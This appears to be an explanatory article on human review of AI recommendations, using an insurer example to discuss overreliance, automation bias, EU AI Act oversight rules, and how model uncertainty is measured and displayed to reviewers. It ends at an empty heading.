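# Human review of AI output: making uncertainty visible and using disagreement and corrections as evidence

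## What human review of AI output is meant to achieve

In a human-in-the-loop system, a machine produces an output and a person can step in before or after it takes effect. Radiologists work this way when software suggests a category for a scan, and so do programmers who read a language model's code before they merge it. The output that the person judges is the *recommendation*, whether it is a label, a decision, a draft or a proposed action. The person is the *reviewer*, who can accept, change or reject the recommendation. Changing or rejecting it is an *override*. An override is also a *correction* if it records what the reviewer thinks the right output is.

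Organisations have people review AI output partly to stop wrong recommendations from doing harm, and partly because somebody has to answer for the decision. Each acceptance or override also gives a little evidence about where the system goes wrong, though this use of review gets less attention. A company that keeps these judgments in a usable form can estimate its system's error rate and work on the causes. A review process can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

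Our example throughout is an insurer whose AI recommends decisions on 10,000 claims a month and gets 800 of them wrong. The recommendations need review because nobody at the insurer knows which 800 are wrong. We assume for now that every claim has a *ground truth*, an answer we could score the recommendation against.

### Four outcomes, two of them mistakes

Once a reviewer has dealt with a claim, it falls into one of four cells.

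| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI is right** (9,200 claims) | A right decision stands | Underreliance: the reviewer discards a right recommendation |
| **AI is wrong** (800 claims) | Overreliance: a wrong decision takes effect | The reviewer catches the error |

*Overreliance* means accepting a wrong recommendation, and *underreliance* means overriding a right one. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that both terms describe what people do, not how they feel about the machine, and match them to "misuse" and "disuse" in Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 typology of automation use. Trust is separate and may not match behaviour. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses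 reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

The *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and the *false override rate* is the share of right recommendations that they override. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of people working with AI has to measure both how well they catch errors and how well they leave correct output alone. Suppose the insurer's reviewers override 60% of the 800 wrong recommendations and 5% of the 9,200 right ones. They fix 480 claims, if every one of those overrides gives the right answer, and spoil 460. The insurer has then paid for 10,000 reviews to reduce the month's wrong decisions from 800 to 780.

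In general, with a catch rate of *c* and a false override rate of *f*, the number of wrong decisions after review is

800 × (1 − *c*) + 9,200 × *f*

and this comes out below 800 only when *c* is more than 11.5 times *f*, since 9,200 divided by 800 is 11.5. If the AI improves until it gets only 200 claims wrong, the required ratio rises to 49. A better system therefore asks for much more discriminating reviewers, or their overrides do net harm. The formula does treat all mistakes as equal, which they are not: if reviewers mostly catch wrongful refusals of large claims and mostly spoil small payments, the insurer may be glad of them at a far lower ratio.

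How often reviewers agree with the AI is a poor measure of how well they review, although it can be tracked without ground truth. If the AI is right on 92% of claims, a reviewer who accepts everything unread agrees with it 100% of the time, while a perfect reviewer agrees 92% of the time. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly criticize research that treats agreement as reliance. They argue for *appropriate* reliance, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

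*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence oneself. It is one cause of overreliance, but overreliance can also occur without it. For example, a reviewer might check a claim thoroughly but accept a wrong recommendation because they misread the policy. According to the pathology paper *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the clearest sign of the bias is when someone starts with the right answer and abandons it after seeing a wrong one from the system. The same paper cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which erroneous clinical decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong judgment by 26%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a less obvious form, found in research on older, non-AI automation, in which users overlook problems that the system has failed to flag.

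*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with category suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Some of the gap may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. The researchers also invented the suggestions, and a 30% error rate after ten correct answers is not typical of a product a hospital would buy. Still, reviewers are there to catch the AI's errors, and even the very experienced readers were wrong in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

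### A chain of eight conditions

For review to catch errors, and for the record to be worth something afterwards, a good deal has to go right in sequence.

1. The system's uncertainty is higher on the recommendations it gets wrong.
2. Reviewers act on the uncertainty that the interface shows them.
3. The cases that need a person reach one.
4. Reviewers can form a view of their own.
5. Reviewers say so when they disagree.
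6. A correction shows what was wrong.
7. The record of reviews supports estimates of error.
8. There is an answer for corrections to converge on.

Five conditions decide whether a given error gets caught, from the uncertainty signal through to speaking up. If each holds for 80% of the errors that met the previous one, a figure chosen only for illustration, then about 33% of errors (0.8 to the fifth power) meet all five. The insurer's reviewers would catch 262 of the 800 wrong claims and miss 538, although no single step looks broken. Anyone who believes that review catches most errors must believe either that every condition holds considerably more often than this or that reviewers can still catch errors when some conditions fail.

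A reviewer who reads every file from scratch does not need an uncertainty display or a careful selection of cases. But at five minutes a claim, this would take the insurer about 830 hours a month, roughly the working time of five people, and give up much of what the AI was supposed to save. Most organisations will want a quicker review, which depends on showing uncertainty and selecting cases well.

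When the later conditions fail, nothing visibly goes wrong on the day. Reviewers may change a payout from €900 to €700 without noting whether the AI misread the invoice or applied the wrong deductible. They may override only the claims that look odd, so the insurer doesn't know how accurate the AI was on the rest. Or two experienced handlers may read the same exclusion clause differently, leaving no agreed standard for whether the AI was wrong. Asking reviewers for approval also has drawbacks, including approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes after a long run of harmless requests.

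*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reason to expect trouble in several links at once. It describes operators in process plants who watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. Designers automate what they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, so automation removes the easy parts of the job and makes the hard parts harder. Operators also get out of practice, which leaves them less prepared for the hard tasks that remain. Manual skill decays without use, and working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback.

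Watching the machine does not keep the operator alert either. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. She noted that making operators keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also pointed out that the company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check it, which she called "an impossible task". If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should override the system's when the two disagree.

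Some of these difficulties don't carry over to an office. A plant operator must keep up with a changing process, but a claim file doesn't change while someone reads it, and checking a policy clause that the AI has cited can be much easier than finding it. The loss of practice and the rarity of errors do carry over. A handler who has spent two years confirming recommendations has settled few claims unaided in that time, and a new hire may never have settled one unaided. The insurer's reviewers see one wrong recommendation in every 12 or 13, and would see one in 50 if the AI improved to 200 errors a month. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training the people who watch them.

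### How human-AI combinations have performed

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The results were compared using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

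The second comparison is the relevant one for review. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the data, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as in the insurer's arrangement. The average combines gains and losses. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). There were losses on tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, and a gain not distinguishable from zero on tasks that involved creating something.

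Two tasks from one study illustrate the split, since both used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI alone again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. People judging hotel reviews spoiled more of the AI's right answers than they fixed wrong ones, by 4 points, while people judging birds fixed more than they spoiled, by 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. This fits the data, but their meta-analysis did not test it directly. They also found that showing the AI's confidence or an explanation had no significant effect on performance.

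The result has held so far with generative AI, which most of those experiments predate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used a pipeline of AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes included a measurement of the AI alone, and removing outlying experiments shrinks the second difference to −0.20, so its size is much less certain than its direction. Combinations in which people and AI handled different sub-tasks did better on both comparisons, but the experiments' features overlap too much to show that dividing the work was the cause.

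Evidence from medicine is thinner but suggests the same thing. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies. Its pooled estimate for diagnostic accuracy draws on two of them, and the confidence interval runs from a near-total loss to a thirtyfold gain. Where studies also tested the model alone, adding a clinician did not always help. For example, in a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through case descriptions with or without a language model. Their median score was 76% with it and 74% without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who did not have it. The physicians who had the model gained almost nothing from it, which looks more like underreliance than overreliance.

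Interventions meant to improve appropriate reliance on AI have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and coded seven as showing a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative effect and six no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 used novices, which matters because the scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that experts were less prone to follow incorrect advice.

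These results don't justify removing the reviewer. The experiments measure how good each participant's decisions are, but not the value of a record that helps engineers fix the system later, or of having a person who can answer to the claimant. The results do make it unsafe to assume that a person who can override a good system will improve its decisions.

### What European law asks for

The European Union has still written human review into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires designers of systems it classes as high-risk to build them, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, halt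 the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to have overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026).

Of the eight conditions, Article 14 covers the power to override most strongly, but it barely addresses whether reviewers will use that power well. It sets no catch rate. It requires a second opinion only for certain biometric identification systems, where at least two competent people must separately verify the identification, and even there it allows exceptions for policing and border control. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for concentrating on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of automation bias. In *The AI Act and the MDR post-market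 requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) worked through the duties for a prostate-scan system and found that guidance on human oversight remains limited.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, and some compliance guides still give that date, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, such as medical devices, that other EU safety laws already regulate.

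## How a model's uncertainty is measured

The first of the eight conditions is that the AI is more uncertain about the recommendations it gets wrong. To check this, the insurer needs a measure that gives each claim a higher number when the AI is less sure. Several such measures exist, and their results often conflict, partly because "unsure" can mean at least four things.

### Four reasons to be unsure about a claim

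| Source of uncertainty | A claim that shows it | What would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The case is ambiguous | The policy excludes "gradual" water damage, and a pipe dripped for nine days before anyone noticed | A ruling on what the clause means |
| The model lacks knowledge | Payment for a roof depends on a regional building rule that the model never learned | More data, or a second opinion from someone who knows the rule |
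| The instruction is underspecified | A customer who insures two laptops writes that "the laptop" is broken | A question to the customer |
| The input is unlike the training data | The insurer receives its first claim for a fire in a home battery | More data on such claims, or a second opinion from someone who has handled them |

A second opinion on the dripping pipe is worth having, but it mostly shows that competent handlers disagree. More training data would show the same disagreement, so the model should still be unsure after a thousand similar claims. Unlike with the building rule, the insurer can spot the problem with the home battery from the claim itself, by measuring how much it differs from everything in the training data. The model may still get the battery claim right if battery fires resemble other electrical fires, but its record on familiar claims is weak evidence about this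 one.

Researchers usually work with only two categories. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the case and remains however much the model learns, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. To separate them, one can train several versions of a model and compare their predictions. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, use the standard formula:

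entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + disagreement between versions

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two possible answers, it runs from 0 bits, when one answer has all the probability, to 1 bit, when each has half. Suppose ten versions of the insurer's model judge two claims. On the dripping pipe, every version gives "pay" a probability of 50%. On the roof, five versions give "pay" a probability of 100% and five give it 0%. The averaged prediction is 50% for both claims, so each has a total of 1 bit. The formula counts that whole bit as ambiguity for the pipe, because each version's own prediction is split evenly, and as lack of knowledge for the roof, because the versions contradict each other.

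The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less clear than this suggests. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that published definitions contradict each other. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many candidate models still fit the data, which would give the roof claim almost none because only two candidates are left. Estimates of the two quantities also tend to rise and fall together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 in experiments that Kirchhof and colleagues cite. An insurer that used them to separate "ambiguous" claims from "unknown" ones would therefore find mostly the same claims in both groups. The laptop claim fits neither category, because the insurer could learn which laptop the customer means by asking one question but not by training the model further.

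A measure can also pick up one source of uncertainty and nearly miss another. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model has to pick it out of 24. As descriptions got vaguer, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 became less accurate, and the probabilities they reported for the pieces became more spread out. When the researchers added look-alike pieces instead, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 percentage points per step, but entropy, which measures that spread, rose only about a fifth as much as it had for vague descriptions. The models often switched to a look-alike and reported almost as much confidence in it. They seldom asked for clarification; GPT-5 asked most often, on 16.7% of instructions when it was given the puzzle as images.

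### Calibration

A model is well *calibrated* if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Suppose the insurer's AI states a confidence with each recommendation, and an audit of all 10,000 claims finds the following.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Share right | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 6,000 | 5,880 | 98.0% | 0.010 |
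| 90% | 2,500 | 2,200 | 88.0% | 0.020 |
| 80% | 1,500 | 1,120 | 74.7% | 0.053 |

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the claims:

0.60 × 0.010 + 0.25 × 0.020 + 0.15 × 0.053 = 0.019

On average, the AI's stated confidence exceeds its accuracy by about two percentage points. Most teams would be pleased with that, but the gap is widest on the claims where the AI expresses the most doubt.

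Real confidence scores take many values, so an analyst has to group them into bins, and the choice of bins affects the expected calibration error (ECE). *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports one signal whose ECE was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10, on the same answers. A small difference in ECE between two models may therefore not reflect a real difference in calibration.

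### Ranking errors below right answers

A well-calibrated model's confidence can still be useless to a reviewer. If the insurer's AI stated 92% on every claim, it would have an ECE of zero, because it is right on 92% of claims. But a reviewer couldn't use that confidence to tell which 800 claims it got wrong.

A model can also have poor calibration but perfectly separate its errors from its correct claims. Suppose a model is right on 92% of its claims, and states 60% confidence on every correct claim and 50% on every wrong one. Its ECE is very poor, at 0.92 × 0.40 + 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.41, but a reviewer who read only the 50% claims would see every error and no correct claims.

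The usual measure of this ability is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model that always states 92% scores 0.5, the 60-and-50 model scores 1, and the AI in the audit scores 0.78.

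Poor calibration is much easier to fix than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. Once the insurer has checked enough past claims, it can relabel "60%" as 100% and "50%" as 0%, but relabelling can't separate claims that all have the same number. If the number is meant to direct a reviewer to errors, AUROC is the better measure to look at first.

Ghosh and colleagues found both faults in small Qwen2.5 models, which answered 28% of 842 questions correctly. Stated confidence had a lower ECE (0.037) than agreement between repeated answers (0.070), but largely because it stayed close to the models' overall accuracy. Agreement separated right from wrong answers about twice as well. It also had a better *Brier score* (0.147, against 0.171 for stated confidence). This score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it penalises both faults,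 and lower is better.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

A system can show a *prediction set* instead of a number. This is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. *Split conformal prediction* builds such lists from the scores of any classification model. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, which works as follows for 99 past claims and 90% coverage.

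1. Set aside 99 claims with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means that the model gave the truth little probability.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Take the one in position ⌈0.90 × (99 + 1)⌉ = 90 as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new claim, score every possible answer in the same way, and list those that score no higher than the threshold.

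Suppose the 90th score is 0.85. On a new claim, the model gives 55% to full payment, 30% to partial payment, 10% to refusal and 5% to suspected fraud. The scores are 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, so the list contains full and partial payment, the two outcomes that score below 0.85. On an easier claim, with 95% on full payment, the list would contain only full payment.

In general, the position is ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where n is the number of claims set aside and α is the share of misses the insurer will tolerate. With 90% coverage and fewer than nine claims, this position is greater than n, so the list has to include every answer.

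The proof starts by ranking the score of the new claim's right answer together with the other 99 scores. If the new claim comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the list contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is uncalibrated or bad, although a bad model produces long lists.

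*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal lists with fixed lists of three answers for photographs of everyday objects. The conformal lists averaged 1.68 answers and contained the right one 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the fixed lists. They were also more useful to the people who saw them, as the next section explains.

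#### Why the guarantee does not cover each claim

The 90% is an average over all claims. Suppose 9,000 of the insurer's claims concern cars and 1,000 concern travel. If the lists contain the right answer for 95% of the car claims and 45% of the travel claims, they contain it for 8,550 + 450 = 9,000 of the 10,000 claims, which meets the guarantee. But a travel handler who read "90%" on the screen would be badly misled. The insurer could calibrate travel claims separately if it had enough of them with known answers. Hullman and colleagues explain that a guarantee for each individual claim is impossible without assumptions about how the data arise. They also point to published work that wrongly describes conformal lists as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty.

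The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of 99 claims the insurer could have set aside. With so few claims, actual coverage typically varies by about 3 percentage points from one set to another. Reducing that variation to 1 point takes around 900 claims.

The rank argument fails if new claims differ systematically from the old ones, as they might after a hailstorm, a change to the policy wording or a new kind of fraud. It also fails if people choose the cases. Cresswell and colleagues criticise an earlier experiment because its designers picked the images by hand, so the stated coverage no longer applied. An insurer would make the same mistake if it calibrated on claims that handlers had picked out as odd, then applied the threshold to all claims.

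Coverage of 90% is also too low to help this insurer. Its AI is right on 92% of claims, so a list containing only the AI's recommendation would do better. At 98% coverage, the lists would omit the right answer on about 200 claims in 10,000. These would be the claims where the model gave the right answer the lowest probability, and many of their lists would contain only one answer, which would be wrong.

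### What language models offer

A classifier that chooses among four decisions produces a probability for each, but a language model that drafts a decision letter does not. To score confidence in the language model's answer, people mostly use token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, or agreement across repeated samples. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on another.

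Language models write one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and compute a probability for every candidate. Combining the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives a score with almost no extra computation. This score measures how likely the model was to write those words, and a model can be very likely to write something false. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, GPT-4.1's token probabilities averaged 0.97 for the pieces it chose, but it chose the right piece 53% of the time. Rescaling the probabilities with a constant fitted to known answers cut ECE from 0.44 to 0.16 but barely changed AUROC, which went from 0.64 to 0.62. Asking the model separately for its beliefs about each piece did about as well, with an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.65. Some providers do not reveal token probabilities.

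Whether token probability or stated confidence looks like the better measure of a model's uncertainty can depend on how they are measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they measured its token probability. Across five open models and four sets of questions, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.70 in both comparisons. Changing the text reversed which measure scored higher in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, counting only reversals too large to be noise.

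Users can get a model's stated confidence without special access by asking for a number. Some recent models state their confidence fairly well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access. But five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, did worst, so newer models do not always have better confidence scores.

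*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the test closest to the insurer's work. Six leading models searched folders of synthetic finance and insurance documents and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. When the folders included irrelevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more, and 81% of those were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 varied its confidence more. A reviewer who read only the answers below 90 would have seen 5 from GPT-5.6-sol, including 4 of its 26 errors, and 37 from Fable 5, including 14 of the 23 errors that had a stated confidence. These counts overstate the errors somewhat, because Sánchez found that the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong for their format. Across the six models, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80 under the original grading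 and about 50% under a provisional regrading.

How a model is asked for its confidence also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence models stated before and after working on a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.50 before to 0.79 after, though gains were modest for factual recall. Ghosh and colleagues asked their small models for a confidence score from 0 to 100 and, separately, whether they would answer or pass if a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost two. The two responses had almost no correlation. When models stated a confidence of at least 90, they still passed 27% of the time.

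*Self-consistency* is the share of repeated answers that agree with the most common one. Measuring it takes more computation because the model has to answer each question several times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. Agreement predicted correctness in every comparison, but weakly. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate, so its agreement was a better guide to correctness.

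*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence and agreement on three open models that reason at length before they answer. The combined signal is a plain average of the two. The figures are AUROC scores. Law is one of the humanities tasks.

| Subject | Stated, 1 answer | Stated, 8 answers | Agreement, 8 answers | Combined, 2 answers |
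| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Science and engineering | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

On average, two answers with both signals work better than eight answers with either signal alone. Law is an exception, and it is probably the closest of these subjects to reading an insurance policy. In law, a single stated confidence is not much better than chance.

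These results seem to conflict with those of Ghosh and colleagues, who found agreement to be the better signal. The results may differ because the studies tested different models. Del and colleagues found that agreement is a weaker signal when a model reasons at length than when it answers quickly, perhaps because a model that reasons at length has already compared several answers before it gives one. The insurer should choose a signal by testing on a few hundred of its own claims with known answers rather than by relying on published averages.

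### Confident errors

On average, the AI in the insurer's audit meets the first condition. Its stated confidence averages 94.5% on the claims it gets right and 86.6% on those it gets wrong. But 120 of the 800 wrong claims have a stated confidence of 99%, the same as 5,880 right claims, so confidence alone can't distinguish them. Even if the AI were perfectly calibrated at 99%, 60 of those 6,000 claims would still be wrong.

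Asking the model again may not expose these errors. A model that has learned an exclusion from an outdated policy template could misread the new template in the same way every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors for which 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They tested how well several methods could tell such errors from right answers, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. *Semantic entropy*, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups, had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples. On consistent errors it fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, about chance (0.5) or worse.

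This is almost true by definition, since a method that looks for variation cannot find errors that do not vary. The other methods also got worse, which is more worrying. Scores for classifiers trained to spot errors from the model's internal activations fell from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. Larger models also made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many consistent ones. If that pattern extends to current models, which the study did not test, then as a system improves, a growing share of its remaining errors will be ones that cannot be detected from its own uncertainty.

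AUROC on consistent errors rose to 0.81–0.93 when Tan and colleagues added the internal activations of a second model that had read the same answer. The two models' mistakes often differed. For example, Llama 3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. But Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong (71%), compared with the 38% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The two findings are compatible, because a second model helps most when it can answer correctly, and Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong. The insurer should therefore treat disagreement between models as a good reason to check a claim, but give less weight to agreement as a reason to skip one.

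Sánchez would rely on evidence instead of confidence by having the system link every statement to a passage that someone else can look up. A handler can then check the exclusion clause itself, whatever confidence the AI stated. This can catch confident errors, but the handler still has to open the file, and only one file in 50 in the 99% group contains an error.

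## How uncertainty is shown and what reviewers do with it

The second condition in the chain is that reviewers act on the uncertainty they see. *U-Lens* (2026) lists three forms in which designers can present it, as a number, a picture or a phrase. In any form, a display can fail by making reviewers more suspicious of everything, which looks like success.

A display is *useful* if it lowers acceptance of wrong recommendations more than acceptance of right ones. Poelitz and colleagues measure this with *action discrimination*, the share of right recommendations that people accept minus the share of wrong ones they accept. This equals the catch rate minus the false override rate, and a reviewer who accepts at random scores zero.

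The insurer's handlers accept 95% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones, which leaves 780 wrong decisions a month. Suppose a warning on every claim lowers both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points. The handlers would catch 80 more errors but reject 920 more right recommendations, raising the total to 1,620 wrong decisions a month. A display that lowered acceptance of wrong recommendations by the same 10 points, but of right ones by only half a point, would leave 746 wrong decisions.

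For the insurer, a display has to be more than useful in this sense. The break-even ratio is still 11.5, so acceptance of wrong recommendations has to fall by more than 11.5 times as many points as acceptance of right ones. Several of the experiments below used an AI that was wrong on 40% to 64% of the cases, where a much cruder display can be worth using. The calculation assumes that a handler who doubts a right recommendation goes on to replace it with a wrong decision. If the handler checks the file and then accepts the recommendation, the insurer loses only time.

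### Percentages and explanations

The simplest display is a percentage beside each recommendation. Poelitz and colleagues summarise a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which people who saw the AI's confidence accepted its high-confidence recommendations more often than its low-confidence ones, but did not make better decisions.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared probabilities with explanations in two experiments. In one, 100 people worked on RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which they had to infer the missing panel of a pattern. Some worked alone, some saw only an AI's answer, and others saw the answer with one of three additions, which were a language model's written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that influenced the answer, or the probability of each option. In the other, 80 people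 answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each group had 20 people, each person did ten problems, and the AI was right on six.

*Recovery* in the table means that a participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one, which is harder than rejection alone.

| Problem and display | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
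| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visual, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual, language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Logic, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic, expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many of the AI's errors as people who saw explanations. With so few people in each group, the differences in correction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the displays. Over ten puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected 0.85 more of the AI's four wrong answers but followed 0.5 fewer of its six right ones, a net gain of about a third of a puzzle. At the insurer's error rate,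 the same changes in behaviour would correct 170 more wrong answers but reject 773 more right ones. Part of the gap between the groups may come from the kinds of error each AI made, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations and a specialised network called DCNet produced the probabilities.

The ranking reversed on the logic questions. People who read a language model's explanation did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, and they were the only group to score higher than the AI's 60%. Showing probabilities was no better than showing the answer alone. Agreement with right answers fell by 7.5 points, and recovery from wrong ones rose by the same amount.

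A plausible reason is that readers can check an explanation of a logic question line by line against the text on the screen, while an explanation of rotating shapes is harder to check against a picture. The experiments did not test this, and the explanations for the logic questions came from a newer model, ChatGPT-5, which could also account for the difference. Claims handling looks more like the logic questions, since a handler can compare an explanation with the policy and the invoice. Even so, the best group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

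Explanations can also raise confidence without improving decisions. In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer visual puzzles three times: unaided, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation or heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% unaided to 49.8% with the AI's answer, then slipped to 48.8% with the explanation or heatmap. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed with the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 at the last step.

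People may also fail to use all the information in the probabilities they see. Cohen and colleagues took the responses of people who saw the AI's probabilities on the visual puzzles and replaced a person's answer with the AI's first choice whenever that choice led the second by more than a threshold. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, though the higher figure may be optimistic because the researchers applied the rule after the fact.

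### Prediction sets

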